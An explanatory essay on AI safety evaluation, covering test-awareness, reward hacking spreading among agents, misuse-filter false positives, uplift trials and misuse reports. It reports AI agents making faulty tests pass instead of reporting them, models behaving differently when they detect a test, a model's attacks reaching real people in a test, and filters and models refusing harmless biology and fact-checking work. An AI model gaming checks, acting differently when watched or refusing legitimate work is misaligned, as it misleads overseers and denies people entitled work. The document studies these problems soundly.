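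The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls the results tentative. But when the author also gave Fable 5.2 a programming problem that nobody had designed as a trap but that had exploitable flaws in its scoring, the model cheated. Good behaviour in obvious honeypots may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models behaved worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for.

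In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

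Staged tests can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The problem is spreading beyond American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models do.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that doesn't recognise a test may still behave well in it because the test lacks whatever would trigger its misconduct. Most staged tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly have agents work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how agents influence one another, with about 20,000 agents in total. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance and included comparison groups, as Summerfield and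 colleagues had urged.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent made the test pass.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

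The teammate's example accounts for only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence in the instructions but no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated. A later experiment kept the sentence and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, so the example still had a large effect.

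Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show the agent a method that works. The results support both explanations. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

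The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though they couldn't see any teammates' work on it. The rate was 32% for agents who had not seen a cheat on the first problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared. The earlier example seems to have affected agents mainly while it remained in the conversation, and their weights never changed.

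In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

An early warning made agents much less likely to copy a cheat. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, only 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied it after the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

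These agents were disposed to cheat but mostly did not when they worked alone. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show whether agents would copy more serious misconduct, such as breaking into another company's systems.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not resist bad examples as well. Vaid cites another 2026 study, with a different set-up, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

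## The costs of false alarms and of misses

Every test described so far can produce both false alarms and misses, so a developer that sets a threshold or builds a filter has to decide which mistake it would rather make. The answer depends on whom each mistake harms, how common it is and how serious the harm is.

### Two kinds of false positive

People who complain that AI companies are too cautious may have either of two mistakes in mind. A developer can conclude that a model has crossed a capability threshold when it hasn't, or the filter that the developer then adds can block a harmless request.

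A false alarm leads the developer to spend money and time on safeguards that the model doesn't need, and gives customers an unnecessary filter. The mistake is also hard to discover. Once the safeguards are on, an absence of attacks could mean that they work or that the model was never dangerous, so a company that adds them because it can't rule out danger may never learn whether they were needed.

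The second mistake, blocking a harmless request, affects one person who had an ordinary reason to ask and who usually notices at once. The two mistakes also compound. If the model can't give an attacker real help, blocking a malicious request prevents little harm, and blocking a harmless one achieves nothing.

A sober driver convicted because of leftover THC is worse off than either group. The driver may face a fine, a driving ban and a criminal record, while someone whose request is blocked often gets an answer from a weaker model. The driver gets a court hearing, but can contest little there under a per se limit.

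The laboratory correctly found that the driver was over the limit, but the limit is a poor guide to impairment. Similarly, a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus has correctly identified the subject as virology. Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter reacting to content outside the range it is meant to cover, so the blocked question may not count as one.

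Misses mostly hurt people other than the user, such as others on the road or the victims of an attack. A company therefore hears from blocked customers every day but may hear nothing about its misses until one causes serious harm. This creates steady commercial pressure to loosen its filters, although fear of being blamed for a catastrophe gives it a reason to tighten them.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

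Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with a new set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

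The average interruption rate across all users is a poor measure of how a filter affects the people it interrupts most. If 2% of sessions concern biology and the filter interrupts nearly all of them, the overall rate could still be well under 5%, even though a biologist could hardly use the model for work.

Anthropic made the filters this broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Harmful and beneficial work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research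 on snake venom.

According to the same post, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. It accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, programmers and other users got the model earlier, but the service was worse for biologists.

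Blocking a harmless request is easier to defend if the older model's answer is nearly as good, but a block can also make the whole task fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after a harmless request. On two of Anthropic's benchmarks for automated computer work, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

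On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules on forbidden content, asked internal and external experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to an older model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork would now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the older model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

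Anthropic's August post applies the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks, while its later *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On either reading, patients and students gained much more than researchers did. Neither post gives the share of dangerous requests that the narrower filter misses. Anthropic says only that it verified that the filter would still generally react to harmful requests and to research that could be misused.

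The evidence about misses comes mainly from the June launch. In over 1,000 hours of testing, a programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief first test. Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

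### Better filters and looser filters

A drop in false alarms can mean that a filter has become more accurate, or only that it has become less strict. In the San Diego trial of sobriety tests, officers wrongly failed 49.2% of the placebo group and were about 1.65 times as likely to fail someone who had smoked THC. Marcotte and colleagues also report how many people made at least two errors on both the walking test and the one-leg test. This criterion picked out fewer of the placebo group, 27.9%, but it also picked out only 47.5% of the THC group, and the ratio of 1.70 was close to the officers' 1.65.

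The stricter standard wrongly flagged far fewer sober people, but it was hardly any better at telling them apart from people who weren't sober. Most of the drop in false alarms came from flagging fewer people overall, which also meant missing more people who weren't sober.

Anthropic's filters have probably changed in both ways. For Fable 5.1, the company reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity filters in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from letting the model look for software flaws, which the earlier filters had blocked. The model still hands off requests to write attacks that exploit those flaws. Allowing more defensive work may well be right, but it changes what the company forbids, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much more accurate the filter became.

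### Researchers whose work resembles misuse

People who study biological risks are especially likely to be blocked, because their work is full of terms that trigger filters. Turner, for example, gave AI agents the manuscript of his biosecurity review, his library of sources and the full papers, and asked them to verify every statistic. This worked well at first, but then nearly every model he tried refused to help, because the review discusses ways to get around safeguards and DNA order screening.

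After checking the review by hand, he warned readers that he might have missed mistakes. The refusals therefore took up his time and slightly harmed safety, since other people who work on biosecurity may rely on the review. This is one person's experience, and he doesn't say whether the refusals came from filters or from the models' own training. Although some of the material might have helped an attacker, the agents were comparing published claims with published sources, which is among the lowest-risk work on this subject.

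Developers can reduce this harm by checking who is asking. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, to people it has vetted. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, whose first participants it enrolled together with the US government. At release, only a set of US organisations had access, although Anthropic said it was working to extend access to international partners. A virologist elsewhere would have had to use an older model, even for harmless work.

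Vetting AI users resembles the medical exemptions in some states' cannabis laws, under which a court may treat two drivers with the same blood THC level differently. Vetting is better justified, though, because a person's identity and employer are some evidence of whether they are likely to misuse a model, while a medical card is no evidence of whether a driver was impaired.

### The release pause of November 2026

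A company can also hold back a model when its misuse filters aren't good enough. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models until it could improve these filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

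In the same announcement, the company said it would separately delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that this delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The release pause had no end date because it depended on the filters.

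In June, Anthropic released a model with a filter that blocked too much, and in November it made everyone wait. Amodei's sentence doesn't make clear whether the filters were missing too many dangerous requests or could catch them only by blocking too many harmless ones. A pause can be the right response to either problem, but it affects all potential customers, whereas overblocking mainly affects biologists and security researchers.

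The company's shareholders didn't seem to expect a large loss. The share price rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, although nobody can separate the effect of the release pause from that of everything else Amodei announced. The company also lost staff time for building models, because it had moved dozens of technical employees from that work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

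Waiting also gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity filters. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A pause therefore only gives defenders some extra time, as do the safeguards on a hosted model.

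### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. The chance that a flagged case is dangerous depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous.

The table applies this to the officers' sobriety tests and to a hypothetical misuse filter. For the sobriety tests, it uses their measured accuracy against the driving simulator and assumes that 10% of the drivers are impaired. For the filter, it assumes that one session in 100,000 is malicious and that the filter catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions.

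| | Sobriety tests | Hypothetical filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1,000 drivers | 10,000,000 sessions |
| Dangerous cases | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous cases flagged | 81 | 95 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 579 | 99,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 0.095%, or about one in 1,050 |

The filter is far more accurate than the officers by both measures, yet its flags are much less often right, because it is looking for something 10,000 times rarer. The same calculation is shorter with odds, the ratio of dangerous cases to harmless ones:

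odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For the officers, the last fraction is 0.809/0.643, or about 1.26, so a failed test barely changes the odds. For the filter, it is 0.95/0.01, or 95. A flag from the filter is therefore strong evidence, but it raises odds of one to 99,999 to only about one to 1,053.

The 10% figure for drivers is also an assumption. In the trial, 38% of all participants drove badly in the simulator, as did 43% of those the officers flagged. Police often stop drivers for weaving or speeding. If half the drivers they stop are impaired, about 56% of those who fail the sobriety tests will be impaired. In that case, the driving that led to the stop is stronger evidence of impairment than the failed tests are.

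A second check can remove many false alarms. CLN, a magazine about clinical laboratories, reports that when researchers added a limit of 2 ng/mL of THC in saliva to the sobriety tests, the share of the placebo group classed as impaired dropped from 49% to zero. However, the trial had already turned away people who arrived with more than 5 ng/mL in their saliva, which would have made a low result more likely. THC in saliva is also a sign of recent use rather than bad driving.

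Adding a second check with the same accuracy to the hypothetical filter would raise the share of correct flags to about one in 12, but lower the share of misuse caught from 95% to 90%. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers that both react to the names of viruses will flag the same virologist twice, and someone flagged repeatedly may be a persistent attacker or may work in a hospital laboratory.

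Closer monitoring can also reduce privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. After customers raised concerns about retention, it developed a system that lets businesses store the data themselves.

The filter's misses are a bigger problem than they seem from the 95% figure, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. A company can close an account after repeated flags, but it will be reluctant to if nearly all the people it flags are innocent.

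### When to act on a small probability

A filter can be reasonable even if few of its alarms are correct. Smoke alarms usually go off because of cooking, but people still install them because a fire is so much worse than a minute of noise.

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, C_false the cost of restricting a harmless case and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one through. Restricting the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Restricting is therefore the cheaper choice when

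p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, it makes sense to act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Criminal courts lean the opposite way. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. An officer's flag that is right 12% of the time falls far below that threshold, but it could justify a less serious step, such as a saliva test. If missing an impaired driver is ten times as bad as giving an unnecessary saliva test, the test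 is justified when the probability of impairment is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The same reasoning supports mild responses to flagged requests. Handing a question to an older model harms an innocent user less than closing their account does, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of misuse.

When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, testing a whole model may not change the decision about safeguards. In the earlier example of a proxy test, a model had about a 32% chance of being dangerous if it passed and a 2.4% chance if it failed. A developer that adds safeguards whenever this chance exceeds 0.1% would add them in both cases, so it would have no reason to run the test. The result would affect the decision only if a miss were between about two and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be thousands of times worse than unnecessary safeguards should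 therefore either install safeguards without waiting for test results or demand far more reliable tests.

Developers can still use a test to decide how strong the safeguards should be. A false alarm about a whole model can be very expensive because it may hold up a release or slow a company's research, so the right ratio for that decision is probably much lower than for a single request.

### What the rule leaves out

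The formula gives precise answers, but nobody has measured the costs that go into it. The hypothetical filter's flags are right 0.095% of the time, just below the 0.1% cut-off for a cost ratio of 1,000, so at that ratio it should not block the requests it flags. Raising the ratio to 1,100 lowers the cut-off enough that it should block them. The two ratios differ by only 10%, and nobody can estimate the cost of a missed bioweapons request that closely, or even to within a factor of 1,000.

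Suppose an engineered epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and a blocked harmless request costs the user $1 in lost time. If one in a million malicious sessions that got through led to an epidemic, the average miss would cost $1 million, and blocking would be an easy decision. If one in ten billion did, the average miss would cost $100, and the filter would do more harm than good. Both rates are guesses about events that have never happened.

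The rule also assumes that a block prevents all the harm. If half of the blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, the necessary cost ratio for the hypothetical filter doubles, from about 1,050 to 2,100. If there is also only an even chance that the model would have given them real help, the ratio doubles again, to about 4,200. An error about a capability threshold can therefore affect the decision about each request. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help, so it would not accept the second adjustment for that model.

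Treating false alarms as minor is also questionable when the blocked work is medical research. Many new drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and in Anthropic's tests nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for this purpose were viable, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. If restrictions delay an effective medicine by a few months, people who would have lived may die, and no one will be able to identify them. The average false alarm could then do much more harm than wasting a few minutes of a user's time, even if most blocked requests were trivial.

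Supporters of strict filters can argue that most drug discovery doesn't depend on one company's newest model, and that an epidemic is harder to undo than a delay in treatment. These points justify some extra caution, but only to a limit. Vetted access is a better answer because the people it covers are less likely to misuse the model. If vetted biologists were ten times less likely to be malicious than other users, only about one in 10,500 of the hypothetical filter's flags on them would be correct, and the case for blocking them would be ten times weaker.

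The rule is also limited because it treats the probability of danger as given. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, because developers' choices change it. A company can spend money on a better filter instead of choosing between the two mistakes its current filter makes. If the hypothetical filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 1% and still caught 95% of misuse, about one flag in 106 would be correct, and blocking would be justified at a tenth of the previous cost ratio. On these grounds, a release pause makes sense if it gives the company enough time to improve the filter that much.

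False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. If employees spent one minute on each of the hypothetical filter's 100,094 flags, they would need about 1,670 hours to find 95 malicious sessions. People who see a thousand false alarms for each real one are likely to stop looking carefully. If they dismissed 40% of the malicious sessions the filter flagged, the system would catch 57% of misuse instead of 95%.

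Automatic blocking avoids that problem, but users adapt to it. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about Anthropic's safeguards and that rivals sometimes cite them to sell their own models. Some researchers will move to a model with weaker protections, and others may learn to reword their questions to sound less like virology. Attackers also try to disguise their requests as ordinary research, so the more often honest scientists reword theirs, the harder it becomes for a filter to tell the two groups apart.

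If a company repeatedly warns that its models may have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and nothing happens, employees and the public may take the next warning less seriously, even if the company's safeguards prevented a disaster.

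## How the effects of a model could be measured directly

The harm from missing a danger is hard to estimate, partly because developers mostly test what a model can do and much less often study what people do with it. Some researchers want evaluators to measure the consequences directly. Effects-based evaluation compares what happens when people have a model with what happens when they don't.

The table lists four ways to do this, roughly in order of how close they come to real harm.

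| Method | Comparison | Outcome | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with human users | Similar people without the model | Success at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task | Real attackers, and any route to harm the task leaves out |
| Realistic task environment | Other models, or human experts, on the same task | Completing a whole simulated operation | Alert defenders, physical obstacles and whether anyone would try it |
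| Observed misuse | Usually none | What people tried to do and how far they got | Undetected misuse, and what the same people could have done anyway |
| Outcomes across a population | The period before release, or places without access | Attacks, victims or losses | The cause of a change, and harms too rare to count |

A trial with human users resembles a driving simulator study, and population figures are the counterpart of crash records.

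### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm people do with a model minus the harm they would do with the tools they would otherwise use. If a model repeats information that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is small, even if the answer looks alarming.

Expected harm depends on the number of attempts (N), the chance that each succeeds (p) and the average damage from a success (D):

H = N × p × D

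marginal risk = H with the model − H without it

Suppose ten people a year attempt some attack, each with a 1% chance of success. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.4 a year. A trial would measure only the change in the success rate, because its organisers decide how many people take part. Reports of misuse give some idea of how many people try, but only population figures reflect both effects.

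Marginal risk also depends on who has the model. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately, each with and without the model, and cites US government guidelines that take a similar approach. It also recommends checking whether the same ability helps defenders, in which case the marginal risk could be negative.

Deciding what "without the model" means is hard. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before AI assistants, so a trial's result depends on which older tools the control group keeps.

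The tools people would otherwise use also keep improving. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and three successive models each add one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only one point over existing tools, yet the chance of success has quadrupled. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the control group's success rate in the 2025 laboratory trial.

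New baselines of that kind may become hard to collect. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* notes that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. It also describes comparing people who have one model with people who have its successor. This is more practical, but a series of such comparisons could hide a gradual rise in uplift unless someone added up the differences.

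### A proposed measure of uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues made a detailed proposal for these trials in January 2026. They want researchers to test people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. The main result would be the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Testing the model alone shows whether people are failing to use its full ability, as novices often did on computer tasks.

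A ratio can mislead readers about the size of an effect. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold uplift, while a rise from 20% to 60% is only threefold but adds 100 times as many successes. An odds ratio makes an increase look larger still. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. If 20% of the comparison group had succeeded, about 54% of those with the model would have, or 2.7 times as many people. Marginal risk is the difference between the two success rates, so a trial should report both rates as well as any ratio.

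If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone in the AI group does, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model gives people an ability they did not have, and would give it the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. If 6.6% of novices can do a task without AI, a control group of ten has about an even chance of containing no successes (0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). A single chance success in the AI group would then be enough to trigger the highest level of scrutiny.

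Many past studies were too small or too poorly documented to support firm conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published results on harmful tasks, but four don't give a sample size and only one has public data. In Anthropic's trials of planning for biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in one report and 1.5 in a later one, and only the first result was statistically significant. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the participants, the scoring, the set-up or chance.

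### How many people a trial needs

When few people succeed, even a large trial contains little information. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm that the test allows, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

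In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling to 13.2%. This one had about 76 in each group, enough to detect only a rise to roughly 22%. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, though many probably measured more common outcomes.

Researchers disagree about which error a trial should guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, because so many published findings fail when others repeat the work. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level but want 95% power, because they think it is worse to overlook a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. Either choice makes the trial much larger:

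| Significance level | Power | People per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 320 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 540 |
| 5% | 95% | 530 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 800 |

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, which may be larger than a doubling. Their example is a fivefold uplift. Detecting that from a baseline of 6.6% takes only about 53 people per group, so the 2025 trial was large enough. Its result also ruled out a fivefold uplift, since the upper end of the interval for the ratio was 2.62.

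The trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold increase in success but far too small to detect a doubling. A fivefold standard seems too lenient for this task. If about 7% of novices can already finish the work, a doubling would add roughly seven successes for every 100 people who tried, which could matter a great deal if the work were dangerous.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure a more common outcome. If 30% of the control group completed an early step, about 39 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But an early step is further from harm. In the laboratory trial, the clearest benefit was in growing cells, but most people who could grow cells could not finish the remaining steps.

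Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop formal hypothesis tests from such studies, partly because regulators don't yet need a yes-or-no answer. But a company that wants to remove a safeguard does need one, and it can't get that from a description of ten volunteers.

### Lessons from the laboratory trial

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. In METR's account of the trial's lessons, Luca Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Evaluators can rerun a question set on each new model, but Righetti points out that models often outscore experts within months, after which the test can no longer rule out danger.

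A trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because most of the expense is fixed. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the completed trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work.

A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running separate trials, perhaps two a year, that each test several models. Companies would still run quick benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict how much models actually help people.

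Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula for making that prediction:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is an estimate from past trials of how much uplift changes with that score. Researchers could then predict a new model's uplift in an afternoon and reserve human trials for spot checks and models with worrying predictions.

The formula would take years to become reliable. Two trials a year with three models each would provide six data points annually, each with a wide margin of error. New models also tend to score higher than any that researchers have tested with people, so the formula would have to predict beyond its data when the answer mattered most. If uplift stayed near zero until models reached some level of reliability and then rose sharply, a formula based on earlier models would miss the rise.

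Trials also have practical problems. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model refuse more requests after it was updated while a trial was being planned. Participants in the control group can secretly use AI, which is much easier to get than an experimental medicine. Participants also know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

Participants may also use the model badly. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, researchers often find that people use AI less than expected, while some rely on it too much. Most of the specialists consulted for the standard thought that participants should have training or experience with AI if a study aims to find the most a model could do. Training both groups makes the comparison fairer, but trained participants may no longer resemble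 ordinary novices.

Even a perfect trial covers only the people and the route to harm that its designers chose. Righetti wants researchers to start developing trials with teams of experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

### Tests in realistic surroundings

Tests in realistic simulated environments avoid many of these problems because they don't need human participants. The UK AI Security Institute can run each new model on the same simulated networks and compare the results. This works well in cybersecurity, where the whole attack takes place on computers. In biology, the designers of a simulation have to make assumptions about how cells, equipment and tired people behave.

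Testers usually compare a model with another model, which shows progress but doesn't measure marginal risk. To estimate that, they would also need to know how human attackers do on the same network with their usual tools. The result would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled a real target. An interviewee running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that realism was one of the team's biggest worries, since nobody would care about uplift on an unrealistic task.

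More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. When the UK AI Security Institute left internet access on during a test of Claude Mythos 5, the model's attacks reached real people. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as advanced laboratories and military systems, and that after recent containment failures, testers should not try to.

### Five biological cases

Developers can also look for misuse among their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biology:

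- A platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and it was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request.
- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models.
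- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system. It took about an hour.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

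These cases show that scientists doing research with possible military uses will go to some trouble to get American AI models. They also show that filters can change what such people use. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

These cases don't show how much Claude increased anyone's ability to cause harm, because there is no comparison group. The poxvirus application might otherwise have taken its author weeks, but writing it was a small part of a project that would need a high-security laboratory and months of experiments. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer later used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The marginal effect of Claude's refusals therefore depends on how useful that other model was, which is unknown.

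The cases also do not prove that anyone was working on a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who thinks it is impossible to tell from these accounts what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Scientists might hide their location just to get the best tools for their careers, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats from Claude.

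The number of cases doesn't indicate how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples and can't count people it failed to detect. In one 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In one case outside biology, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. This case is closer to harm than any laboratory trial, but it doesn't show whether the group would have got that far with other software or a hired engineer.

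### Software flaws and attacks

Several organisations count software flaws and track which ones attackers use, which gives cybersecurity something closer to crash records. Researchers recorded more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). The security company VulnCheck says people found most of them with the help of AI.

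Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November, compared with another organisation's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400, with nearly seven weeks of the year left.

A newly recorded flaw was already in the software, and the maker can fix it only after somebody finds it, so a new record is not itself a harm. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

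But discovery by defenders can also help attackers. An AI agent found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of the announcement, and five more were doing so within a week.

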